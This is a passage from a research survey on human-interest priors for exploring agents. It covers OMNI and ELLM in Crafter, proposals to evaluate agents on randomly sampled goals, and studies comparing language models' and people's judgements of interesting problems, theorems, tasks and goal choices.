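$$\frac{0.001}{15.09} \approx 0.000066$$

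of the draws, or about 66 in a million. Each interesting task gets 6.6%, and the 90 boring tasks together get 0.6%. An even choice among the 105 tasks would give each of them 0.95%, about 144 times what a boring task gets under OMNI.

Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 million steps, with episodes of at most 1,500 steps. If every episode ran to that limit, there would be about 66,700 episodes, and a given boring task would come up four or five times. If all tasks were equally likely to be chosen, it would come up about 635 times. Shorter episodes would raise both counts but not change their ratio.

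Four or five attempts at a rare skill will probably not produce a single success. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds by luck once in 100 attempts, and no other task teaches the skill. The agent then has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once under OMNI, compared with 99.8% if tasks are chosen evenly. Without a success, it has no reward to learn from, so for skills like this a soft exclusion has almost the same effect as a hard one.

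High learning progress cannot offset a boring label either. OMNI converts progress to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for average progress, then multiplies it by 0.001 if the task is labelled boring. A boring task therefore never gets a weight above 0.001, even if the agent is suddenly improving at it, while an interesting task with average progress gets 0.5. The label can change, because OMNI sorts the tasks again after each round of testing. But the new sorting depends on success rates, and the agent's success rate has little chance to improve on a task it hardly practises.

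A method from Matthews and colleagues could soften these exclusions further. An ordinary goal-conditioned agent may learn from each step only about the goal it is pursuing. Their network, LEO, has a separate output for every goal on a list, so it can learn about all of them from a single step. With 512 goals, this slowed training by only about a third. In the full version of Craftax, an agent that learned only about its current goal never obtained coal when told to. A combined agent learned from the times it had found coal while doing something else, and succeeded 57% of the time. An agent with a human-interest prior could learn neglected goals in the same way, if they are on the list and it sometimes reaches them by accident.

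### What the missing pickaxe blocks

In Hafner's tree of achievements, omitting one achievement can block many others. A player needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone and coal. The player then needs stone to place a stone, build a furnace, and make a stone pickaxe or stone sword. The stone pickaxe lets the player collect iron for an iron pickaxe and iron sword, and the iron pickaxe lets the player collect diamonds. Ten achievements therefore depend on the wood pickaxe. An agent that never makes one misses those ten and the pickaxe itself, so it can unlock at most 11 of the 22.

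Defeating a skeleton is not among the ten, although skeletons live in caves. One of Hafner's agents defeated a skeleton in 0.7% of episodes but collected stone in only 0.2%, so it must sometimes have defeated a skeleton without collecting stone.

How bad the omission looks depends on the measure. Imagine an agent that always unlocks the 11 achievements it can reach and never the others. Crafter's standard score combines the success rates $s_i$, in percent, as

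$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \ln(1 + s_i)\right) - 1,$$

which gives this agent $\sqrt{101} - 1$, or about 9%. The average number of achievements, which Du and colleagues used, gives it half of the maximum. Their ELLM agents averaged about 6, well below the ceiling of 11, so they still had a good deal to gain without a pickaxe. The oracle's lead of three achievements may come partly from pickaxes and what they open up, but an average cannot show this.

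An agent may still make the pickaxe by chance. It only has to choose the right action near a table while carrying wood. ELLM's agents typically learned to place tables, so they would sometimes have been near one. In Hafner's tests, random play produced a wood pickaxe in 0.3% of episodes, and the two novelty-driven agents made one in 2.5% and 3.3%. However, Hafner's agents had 17 actions, while Du and colleagues' agents had 260, so a random action was about 15 times less likely to be the right one for Du and colleagues' agents.

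To learn from making a pickaxe by chance, the agent also needs a reward that depends on having one. Codex suggested mining stone, which might have provided such a reward. But Du and colleagues counted a goal as reached when the agent tried the action in front of the right object. An agent could occasionally earn the reward for mining stone without a pickaxe, so this reward gave it little reason to make one.

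Mining stone, one of the later tasks, could have shown how much the omission hurt performance. But every pretraining method failed when the only reward was for the stone itself. Du and colleagues therefore added a reward for each step on the way, including making the pickaxe, the goal that the language model had left out.

### Who chose the goals that count

Experimenters can detect a missed goal only if their test scores it or something that depends on it. Crafter scores the pickaxe, so it can expose gaps in a model's knowledge of the game. It is much less suited to exposing a bias towards human interests, because its 22 achievements are themselves one designer's choice of meaningful goals. It gives no score for Hafner's bridges, tunnels and ambushes in themselves.

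*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) depends even more directly on human preferences. The researchers asked 372 online workers where objects belong in a tidy house. Ten people judged each pairing of an object category with a type of room, and a place counts as correct if more than half of them chose it. For about 90% of the data, agreement was only fair to moderate, even after the researchers kept the eight most consistent judgements out of each ten. People disagreed most about things like fruit, medicine and packaged food. An agent that puts crackers where a large minority would keep them can therefore fail. The researchers also defined a softer score, the share of people who agree with a placement, but it still rewards matching human preferences. That is reasonable for a tidying robot, but it means the test cannot reveal any disadvantage of following those preferences.

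In OMNI's Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose the interesting tasks and made the boring ones by adding numbers to them. The 1,023 impossible tasks were only names with a success rate fixed at zero. The pool therefore had no possible task that was both different in kind from the interesting ones and boring to a person, so the experiment could not show whether the prior misses such goals.

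The kitchen experiment had no fixed pool of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated each method only on tasks it had already sampled. If GPT-4 never proposed a task, OMNI's agent was never tested on it. This was a practical choice because the space of tasks was infinite, but it meant the evaluation could not show which goals a method had missed.

The best evidence that exclusion does little harm also comes from OMNI, whose Crafter agents learned more of the boring tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone. This refutes the simplest objection, that an agent will fail to learn whatever it seldom practises. But the boring tasks required mostly the same moves as the interesting ones, so the result is weak evidence about goals that need different skills.

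The experiment with synonyms is a harder test. Ninety tasks counted as interesting, including the synonyms. OMNI learned 66 of these even though GPT-3 had labelled the synonyms boring, and the oracle, which gave the synonyms full weight, also learned 66. The two differed on the numerical repeats, of which OMNI learned about 241 and the oracle about 323. Neither system gave the repeats much practice. The oracle's agents probably picked them up while practising the synonyms, which OMNI's agents had less opportunity to do.

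The main loss was therefore in tasks that build on the synonyms, rather than in the synonyms themselves. Counting only the interesting tasks would have shown no difference between OMNI and the oracle. To find the harm from excluding a goal, researchers may have to measure performance on other goals too.

### A test with goals drawn at random

A fairer test would score agents on goals drawn at random from everything they could possibly reach, whether or not anyone finds those goals interesting. The idea has precedents. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) already assumes test goals drawn evenly from the whole set. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a similar measure success coverage and defines it as

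$$S(\pi) = \frac{1}{V(\mathcal{G}^*)} \int_{\mathcal{G}^*} P(\pi \text{ achieves } g)\, dg,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mathcal{G}^*$ is the space of all valid goals and $V$ is its volume. In words, this is the average chance of success over all valid goals. The study estimates it by dividing the space into a grid and drawing 30 goals from each part. *GRIMGEP* (2020) adds a useful condition: the learner should not know which goals the test will use.

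Matthews and colleagues' CraftaxGC is the closest existing benchmark. Its smaller list of 136 goals covers amounts of each material, tools, and what is next to the agent on each side. An average over this list would be far more sensitive to a missing pickaxe than an average over easy achievements, because at least 45 of the goals require one, counting the pickaxe itself, quantities of stone, coal, iron and diamonds, better tools, and standing next to a furnace. If their agent lost its successes on those goals, its average would fall by about 15 percentage points. However, they did not test a human-interest prior, and they wrote the list themselves, though much less selectively than Hafner.

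*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures exploration more directly, with language models as the agents. Each agent had 100 steps in a text world, such as a simulated household, and no task. Its score was the share of a hidden checklist of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. Agents trained to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar things, which the paper attributes to acting on prior knowledge before learning about the surroundings. This resembles the harm critics fear from a human-interest prior, but training on tasks may be the cause here. The checklist also reflects what the researchers think a competent explorer should find.

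In practice, the hardest part is listing every reachable state. *Skew-Fit* (2019) points out that sampling uniformly from all the images a robot's camera could record would require knowing which images are possible. A workable substitute would be to pool the states reached by many different explorers, including random players, novelty seekers, agents with human-interest priors and people. The list would then not depend on any single method, but it would still omit states that none of them had reached.

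Drawing goals evenly from a list is not neutral either, because the mix depends on how the list divides up the world. CraftaxGC has four goals for standing next to a tree, one for each side, and only one for making a wood pickaxe. Most goals drawn from a large environment would probably be trivial, so a defender of human-interest priors could reasonably dismiss a low overall score. Testers should therefore report results separately for goals the prior favours and goals it excludes.

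Testers would also need a control for the number of excluded goals. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that bars agents from practising a random set of goals and then measures how many of those goals they can still reach. To test a human-interest prior, one group of agents could train with the prior, a second with as many goals barred at random as the prior excludes, and a third using learning progress with no goals barred. All three would get the same number of steps. To score agents that cannot take arbitrary commands, testers could train a new agent on each sampled goal and let the original agent choose some of the new agent's exploratory moves, as Du and colleagues did for their seven tasks.

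If agents with the prior reached the excluded goals about as often as agents without it, the exclusions would do little harm. If they did worse on those goals but better on the ones people value, the two sides would know how much was lost and gained, though they would still disagree about how much the excluded goals matter. The most damaging result for the prior would be if, after longer training, its agents fell behind on the valued goals as well, because that would suggest that the prior had removed stepping stones they needed.

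## Whether language models share people's judgements of what is interesting

ELLM and OMNI take their priors from language models on the assumption that a model trained on human writing has learned what people find interesting. OMNI's designers checked this only against their own classification of tasks, after giving the model worked examples. Several researchers have since compared models with larger groups of people and found anything from close agreement to almost none.

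Whether a language model shares people's judgements of what is interesting depends largely on what it has to do. Exploration systems rely on models to rank things that already exist, invent new ones, and choose goals one after another while the model learns. OMNI's model mostly sorts a given list of tasks, and ELLM's model invents goals. OMNI-EPIC's model invents tasks and then judges them, while Intelligent Go-Explore's model repeatedly chooses which state to return to.

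### Ranking problems, pictures and theorems

Language models come closest to people's judgements of interest when the models rank items. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems. A straight-line fit to a model's average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's averages, depending on the model ($R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.78). Comparing one half of the people with the other gave an $R^2$ of 0.72, so the best models matched people's averages about as well as people matched each other.

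The set has only eighteen problems, though, and the researchers included one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", to catch careless raters. Rating that problem lowest probably raises a judge's $R^2$ considerably.

Averages also hide how much people disagree. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model asked three times answers 50 each time. The averages are identical, but the ratings have to move by 20 points on average to turn one set into the other. Mishra and colleagues used this measure, called the Wasserstein distance, and found that two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. GPT-5 was 21.2 points from the people, and Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, was 12.4. The closest pool of models, three from the Mistral family plus OpenAI's o3, was 9.1 points away.

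The models' ratings also seem to depend more on difficulty than people's do. For the average person, difficulty accounted for about half of the variation in interest ($R^2$ of 0.47). For the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it accounted for at least 90%. Exploration guided by such ratings would tend to skip easy tasks that people enjoy. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting to them. Their answers covered the whole scale, whereas most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers for each quality.

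Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, found that GPT-4o's judgements of which images are interesting also agreed partly with people's, and more closely than earlier methods did. They then used its comparisons of pairs of images to train a ranking model, much as Sancaktar and colleagues trained a reward for their robot.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, looked at which theorems mathematicians had already singled out, rather than collecting ratings. The main source was Mathlib, a shared library of machine-checked mathematics with about 237,000 hand-written theorems. Contributors had marked 3,205 of these as the main results of their files. Four lists of famous or standard results linked to 414, and comments in the code gave names to 1,684.

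Gangloff then compared two ways of predicting these choices. One was a weighted sum of 15 features of each theorem, most of them simple measurements, such as the ratio of proof length to statement length and the length of the chain of earlier results the theorem depends on. The other used Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 language model, to rate from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, without giving the model the theorem's name.

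The score for both is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a theorem people singled out gets a higher rating than one they did not. For $m$ singled-out theorems with ratings $a_i$ and $n$ others with ratings $b_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i > b_j],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and a tie counts as half. Suppose two singled-out theorems get ratings of 8 and 5, and three others get 6, 3 and 2. The 8 beats all three and the 5 beats two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ratings give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

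On about 24,000 theorems for which the judge could also read the proof, the results were:

| What mathematicians did with the theorem | Features | Judge | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it as a main result | 0.748 | 0.761 | 0.790 |
| Put it on a list | 0.775 | 0.820 | 0.834 |
| Gave it a name | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.835 |

Only the judge's lead on the lists is large enough to rule out chance. Gangloff attributes it to knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. The judge's lead was much the same on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of famous theorems, and it had no lead on theorems with names, so simple memory of famous statements would not explain it. The judge also did not depend on having read the papers, since it picked out the results that authors mention in their introductions slightly better in papers posted after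 its release (0.70) than in older ones (0.67).

The near-tie is more impressive for the judge than it looks, because the feature weights were fitted to mathematicians' choices and the judge had no such training. But the result also means that, in a field with good records, a designer can get much of the same information without a large language model.

Neither method is very selective. Ordinary theorems in Mathlib outnumber marked ones by about 73 to 1. In a subfield with 100 marked theorems and 7,300 others, an AUROC of 0.79 means that a marked theorem ranks below about 1,500 of the others on average. An explorer that kept only its top-rated results would therefore keep many that mathematicians pass over.

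Both methods did poorly at identifying which definitions Mathlib's contributors mark as important. The judge scored 0.549, barely above chance, and the features scored 0.609. Measures of how much later work used the definition scored 0.677, although such measures had added nothing for theorems. Mathematicians apparently value a theorem for its content, but a definition for what it lets them do next. In this respect a definition is like a stepping stone, and Gangloff suggests that an exploring program should keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. OMNI-EPIC instead discards tasks that its model finds uninteresting before trying them.

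The judge also had trouble telling real theorems from near-copies. For 1,467 of the singled-out theorems, a language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial rewordings, and a proving program confirmed which were true. The judge ranked the real theorem first in 34% of these groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. OMNI also uses a model to judge whether a task is a dull variation on something the agent can already do, but its numerical repeats are much easier to spot.

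Interest is harder to predict when it depends on the person. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had GPT-4 write research ideas for 110 group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, using the titles of the leaders' recent papers. Each leader rated ideas for projects that would combine their work with a colleague's. The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40 out of 5, and the most common rating was 1.

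GPT-4o then compared ideas two at a time, and Gu and Krenn turned the results into a ranking, as chess ratings do. The ranking picked out ideas rated 4 or 5 with an AUROC of 0.67. A small neural network trained on the leaders' own ratings scored 0.63 but did slightly better among the five highest-ranked ideas, of which the leaders liked 49%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. The leaders liked about a quarter of the ideas overall, so either method would save scientists some reading, but about half of its top suggestions still would not interest them.

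The same study casts some doubt on using citations as a stand-in for interest, as the system in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* does. Ideas built on pairs of topics with high predicted citations averaged 2.35, while ideas built on random pairs averaged 2.45. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if citations tracked what scientists find interesting.

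### Inventing something to do

A model can invent things that people like but that differ from what people would invent. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind Intelligent Go-Explore) tested both the appeal of models' inventions and their similarity to people's. The researchers gave 176 people a list of objects in an imaginary living room and asked them to make up tasks to pass the time, each with a goal and a way of keeping score. Some lists included another person, and others included a mannequin instead.

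GPT-4o got the same instructions under two conditions. In the "raw" condition it saw only the task. In the "matched" condition it also got one participant's psychological profile, including personal values and thinking style, so that each participant had a counterpart. Lu and colleagues then sorted all the tasks by theme with a program that groups similar texts.

People came up with a fairly even mix of physical, household and mental activities. In the matched condition, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were "mental and artistic", such as writing or playing music. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks and 5% of the matched model's. When the list included another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, for example a pillow fight, compared with 29% of the raw model's and 24% of the matched model's, so the profiles did not make multiplayer tasks more common.

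A new group of 75 participants then rated the tasks without knowing their source. They found the matched model's tasks more mentally demanding, less physically demanding, more novel and more fun than people's. The comparison may somewhat favour the model, because the raters saw only its first task for each profile but all 575 human tasks, including any that people added only to reach the required three. Even so, these ratings give no evidence that GPT-4o misjudges what people enjoy.

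ELLM and OMNI look for goals that people would find sensible or interesting, and GPT-4o did well by that standard. The main problem for a human-interest prior is the mix of tasks. An agent that practised only GPT-4o's suggestions would spend little time on housework, physical activity or other people. Lu and colleagues suggest that one cause is training on human feedback, which rewards answers that raters find engaging and so discourages ordinary ones such as resting or cleaning. They tested only GPT-4o, and only through text.

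Models have also done reasonably well at inventing mathematics problems and research ideas. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems and removed the faulty ones by hand. People gave the remaining problems average ratings between 59 and 63 out of 100. In a small comparison by Gu and Krenn, seven PhD students wrote research ideas for six group leaders in physics-related fields, with ten minutes per idea and no internet. The students' ideas averaged 2.47 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.58 for those of the newer GPT-5.2. These differences are too small to show whether the students or the models did better.

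The 12 models in the mathematics study agreed well with people about how interesting human-written problems were. On problems written by models, the best correlation with people's ratings was only 0.34, which was not statistically significant, and the models that had judged human-written problems best showed no advantage. This result is tentative because there were so few ratings, but it matters for OMNI-EPIC, which depends on models to judge what models have invented.

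### Choosing goals over time: the potion game

An explorer also has to decide when to stay with a goal and when to try another. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that systems such as OMNI assume that models make these choices as people do, and that nobody had tested this by comparing models' choices with people's. They took a computer game that 175 people had played as apprentice alchemists and had five language models play a text version 50 times each.

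On each turn, the player picks one of six potions as a goal and chooses ingredients in order. The player then learns whether the recipe was right. Four potions need two of four available ingredients, which allows 12 possible sequences, and the other two need all four, which allows 24. Some potions are themselves ingredients of others, so one recipe can help with the next.

After a short practice, players had 144 turns to try to make whichever potions they liked. They were then tested on every potion four times, without being told if they were right. The test was a surprise, and the human players earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn was largely for its own sake. The test also measures knowledge separately from success rate, because a player who finds one recipe early and repeats it will succeed on nearly every turn but know only one of the six potions.

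To measure how widely a player spread their choices, Molinaro and colleagues used goal entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of turns spent on potion $i$, and a potion that the player never chose adds nothing. A player who always picks the same potion has an entropy of 0. Splitting the turns evenly between two potions gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and splitting them among all six gives the maximum, $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. The measure ignores order, so a player who works through the potions in a regular cycle gets the same score as one who picks at random.

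These are averages over players or runs. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to imitate people.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Chose the same potion as last turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
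| Right recipe, free turns | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Right recipe, surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

People's entropy was 1.67, which is what a player would get by dividing the turns evenly among about five potions. People tended to learn the recipes one by one and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept making it, which is why it succeeded on 87% of its free turns but only 22% of the test. Its median test score was 17%, or one potion in six. Qwen3 did much the same.

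In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often chose the first potion on the list, and it rarely found the recipe. Its 62% for two-ingredient potions probably reflects which potion was listed first more than a preference for easy ones. Centaur spread its choices widely but learned little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It repeated potions about as often as they did, showed no stronger preference for easy ones, and was the only model that regularly cycled through the potions. It also learned almost every recipe, which was more than most people did. However, its runs were more alike than people's, and its goal entropy was significantly lower.

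Molinaro and colleagues then tried to make the models behave more like people. Asking them to reason step by step raised Gemini's entropy to 1.70 and Qwen's from 0.20 to 0.73, but lowered GPT-5's to 0.04. Telling the models to act as the students in the original experiment left GPT-5 and Qwen almost unchanged. Replacing potions with acrobatic moves or invented words made little difference to the models' choices. The newer GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web browser, had an entropy of 0.30 and often repeated recipes that had already failed.

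A second game, about filling fishing nets, tested how long players hold on to a goal after a better one appears. People hold on too long. Gemini and Qwen did so to a similar degree and GPT-5 did so more, while Centaur abandoned goals too early. Claude never switched in 30 of its 40 runs. The data from the original experiment were public, so the models that resembled people may have been trained on them.

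The potion game's instructions limit what its results can show about exploration. They explained how to make potions but didn't tell players to learn all of them, so a model that keeps making one potion is arguably following them. People got the same instructions, but they may get bored or suspect that the experimenters want more. OMNI's prompt, by contrast, tells the model to act as a player who wants to learn as many skills as possible. Nobody has yet reported how GPT-5 plays the potion game with that prompt. All five models are also more than a year old.

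### Why the answers differ

Ranking is the easiest of these abilities to learn from text, because people often write about which theorems, pictures or puzzles they like. The model also judges items that are already complete, and a mistake about one does not affect the next. A researcher who averages over many items will find good agreement even if the model misjudges quite a few.

When a model invents tasks, it is no longer choosing from a full set of options. Ratings cover only the tasks it produces, not those it leaves out, so a lopsided set can still score well. The living-room study revealed the imbalance only because people had done the same exercise.

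When a model chooses goals in sequence, a modest bias on each turn has large effects. A player who repeats the last goal 54% of the time changes goal about 66 times in 144 turns, while one who repeats it 93% of the time changes about 10 times. Choosing well also requires tracking one's own progress, and human writing contains no information about how far a particular learner has got.

OMNI's measure of learning progress and ELLM's rule against repeats avoid part of this last problem, so GPT-5's habit of repeating one potion would do less harm in those systems than in one that let the model choose freely. Intelligent Go-Explore is more vulnerable to the problem because its model makes a long series of choices. So is any search like Picbreeder, which a later section covers.

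No study has tested the same models on ranking, inventing and choosing in the same setting, so some of the differences between results may come from the models, the prompts or the subject. The mathematics study comes closest because it covers both ranking and inventing. In that study, the models that ranked problems most like people did not write more interesting ones.

### If the taste is the model's own

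If a language model's taste differs from people's, the gains that ELLM and OMNI reported would still stand, because they are measured by what the agents learned. But there would be less reason to expect similar gains elsewhere, since that expectation rests on models having absorbed people's sense of what will prove useful later. A preference for music, or for whatever comes first on a list, does not reflect that sense, so a designer would have to show by experiment that it helps.

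The likely omissions would change too. Critics of human-interest priors worry that they leave out goals no person would care about. GPT-4o's tasks suggest that a prior can also neglect goals people care about a great deal, such as physical tasks and tasks involving other people, which might be most of a household robot's job.

In the potion game, runs of the same model were also far more alike than people were, so a model would probably leave out the same goals if it were run again. Combining different models may help. It improved the match with people's ratings of mathematics problems, although adding more models to the best combination tended to make the match worse.

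Replacing the model with people would not supply one agreed standard either, because how much people agree depends on the subject. Gangloff found that a single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power for each of the three ways that Mathlib's users single out theorems. Individual authors also had stable tastes, but these differences were small by comparison. The people in the living room differed more, and those who valued openness to change invented tasks that raters found more novel and more fun. In some settings, human choices are not the best ones to copy. Gemini learned more recipes than people did, and Molinaro and colleagues say that a match with people is not always desirable.

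### Putting people in the model's place

None of these studies trained an exploring agent on the judgements they compared, so they cannot show how much the differences matter for exploration. One way to find out would be to run OMNI twice, once with a language model labelling tasks as boring and once with people doing it. The environment, learner, amount of training and measure of learning progress would stay the same. The model and the people would be given the same description of what the agent can do and the same question, without worked examples that give away the answer.

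Having a person label the tasks would be laborious but possible. In Crafter, OMNI's agents learned about 82 of the 105 achievable tasks. Labelling all 105 each time the agent mastered another one would require about 8,600 yes-or-no answers per run, or fewer if the system reused earlier answers. The pool would also need tasks that differ in more than the quantity required, because people and models will nearly always agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is a repeat.

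A third set of runs, with the model's labels shuffled at random among the tasks, would control for the number of tasks marked as boring. Several people and several models should each guide separate runs, since any one person's or model's preferences could be unusual.

The most informative tasks would be those on which people and the model disagree, and any later tasks that build on them. If agents guided by people did better on these tasks, designers would have good reason to pay for human judgement, at least for the disputed cases. If both groups of agents did equally well, the differences between people's and the model's judgements would matter little for this kind of exploration, however large they are in a potion game. If the model's agents did better, the prior would be useful for some reason other than its similarity to human interest.

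## What happens in worlds where common sense misleads

Even a language model that shared people's judgement perfectly would give poor advice in a world that people misjudge. Researchers have altered games to create such worlds and measured how people and language models perform in them. In most of these experiments, the player acts on its own expectations, whereas in ELLM and OMNI a language model only advises a separate learner.

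### A game with its pictures changed

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a browser game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made versions that changed how things looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. Each version had 120 new players, who knew the controls but not the goal.

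| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space drawn to resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects drawn as misleading ones | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
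| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual clue to what anything is | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

In the last version, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Three of the versions show what a prior is worth when it is right, absent or wrong. Players finished in 1.8 minutes with ordinary pictures and in 4.3 minutes with plain blocks. They took 6.1 minutes when coins and ice cream replaced the dangers, and spikes and enemies replaced the key and the door. Compared with having no clue, accurate pictures saved 2.5 minutes and misleading ones cost 1.8. Someone who meets both kinds of game therefore gains on average from trusting the pictures if they are accurate in more than

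$$p^* = \frac{T_{\text{wrong}} - T_{\text{none}}}{T_{\text{wrong}} - T_{\text{right}}} = \frac{6.1 - 4.3}{6.1 - 1.8} \approx 0.42$$

of the games, where $T$ is the average time. The figure of 42% holds only for this game, but the same sum would work for any prior whose gains and losses someone had measured.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a curiosity-driven agent, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Disguising the objects, hiding them among decoys or filling the empty space made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats similar patterns in the same way, which is itself a kind of prior.

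In a first test on a small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with altered ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Even with the altered pictures, people were some 600 times quicker than the agent, which had never had familiar pictures to rely on. They still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the player left.

A prior can lower a player's reward as well as slow the player down. In another small game, a robot stands near a princess, and rewards are hidden in the empty space around them. All thirty people who played assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Of the experiments with people, this one comes closest to the worry about human-interest priors, because the players achieved what they thought was the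 goal and never discovered the other rewards.

### Training a language model in an unfamiliar world

Language models can also become worse at finding alternatives. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small language models by reinforcement learning to play games themselves. They tracked two measures. Pass@1 is how often a single attempt succeeds, and Pass@k is how often at least one of $k$ attempts does. If every attempt at a puzzle has an independent chance $p$ of success, then

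$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose a model faces four puzzles and has a 20% chance of solving each one per attempt. Its Pass@1 is 20%, and its Pass@8 is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. After training, it always solves the first puzzle and never solves the others. Pass@1 has risen to 25%, but Pass@8 has fallen to 25%, because the seven extra attempts repeat the same failed route. Chen and colleagues call this pattern exploration collapse.

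The unfamiliar games were Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole, and a small form of Sudoku. These are success rates in percent before and after ordinary training:

| Model | Sokoban, Pass@1 | Sokoban, Pass@8 | FrozenLake, Pass@1 | FrozenLake, Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
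| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

The collapse did not occur in every setting. Pass@8 fell for all four models in FrozenLake, but in Sokoban it rose for two and barely changed for a third. In Sudoku, three of the models solved nothing to begin with, and the fourth's Pass@8 fell from 11.3% to zero. In two more familiar settings, a household described in plain English and an online shop, both measures rose.

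Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot read the unfamiliar worlds properly. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely symbols a model is in effect choosing between when it predicts the next one. On Sokoban boards written as grids of punctuation marks and letters, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 164. Guessing at random among the seven symbols that can occur would have given a perplexity of 7. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in words reduced the model's perplexity to about 20.

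Their remedy, SPA, starts with those coordinates. The model then plays the game and, before each move, writes down the current state and the state it expects next. The researchers replace these descriptions with the true states and train the model on the corrected record before starting reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a Pass@1 of 25.6% with ordinary training, 52.7% with the coordinates alone and 59.8% with the whole method, so most of the gain came from making the board readable. In FrozenLake the corresponding scores were 22.1%, 27.6% and 70.9%, so practice in prediction mattered more. Pass@8 rose to 69.5% in Sokoban and 75.0% in FrozenLake, well above its level before any training.

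The method needs a simulator that reveals the true state. When the model trained on its own descriptions instead, its Pass@1 in Sokoban was only 39.2%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, and their models were very small. A 20-billion-parameter model solved every FrozenLake puzzle in at least one of eight attempts without any additional training.

Another result suggests that a prior can help even in an unfamiliar world. When the researchers collected the practice games with random moves instead of the model's own, the final Pass@1 in Sokoban was 20.2%. In the random games, a fixed sentence also replaced the model's reasoning, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

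These results concern worlds that are hard to read, and nothing in Sokoban contradicts what people know about pushing boxes. They therefore provide little evidence about what happens when common sense is wrong.

### A missing light bulb, and a game built on ordinary meanings

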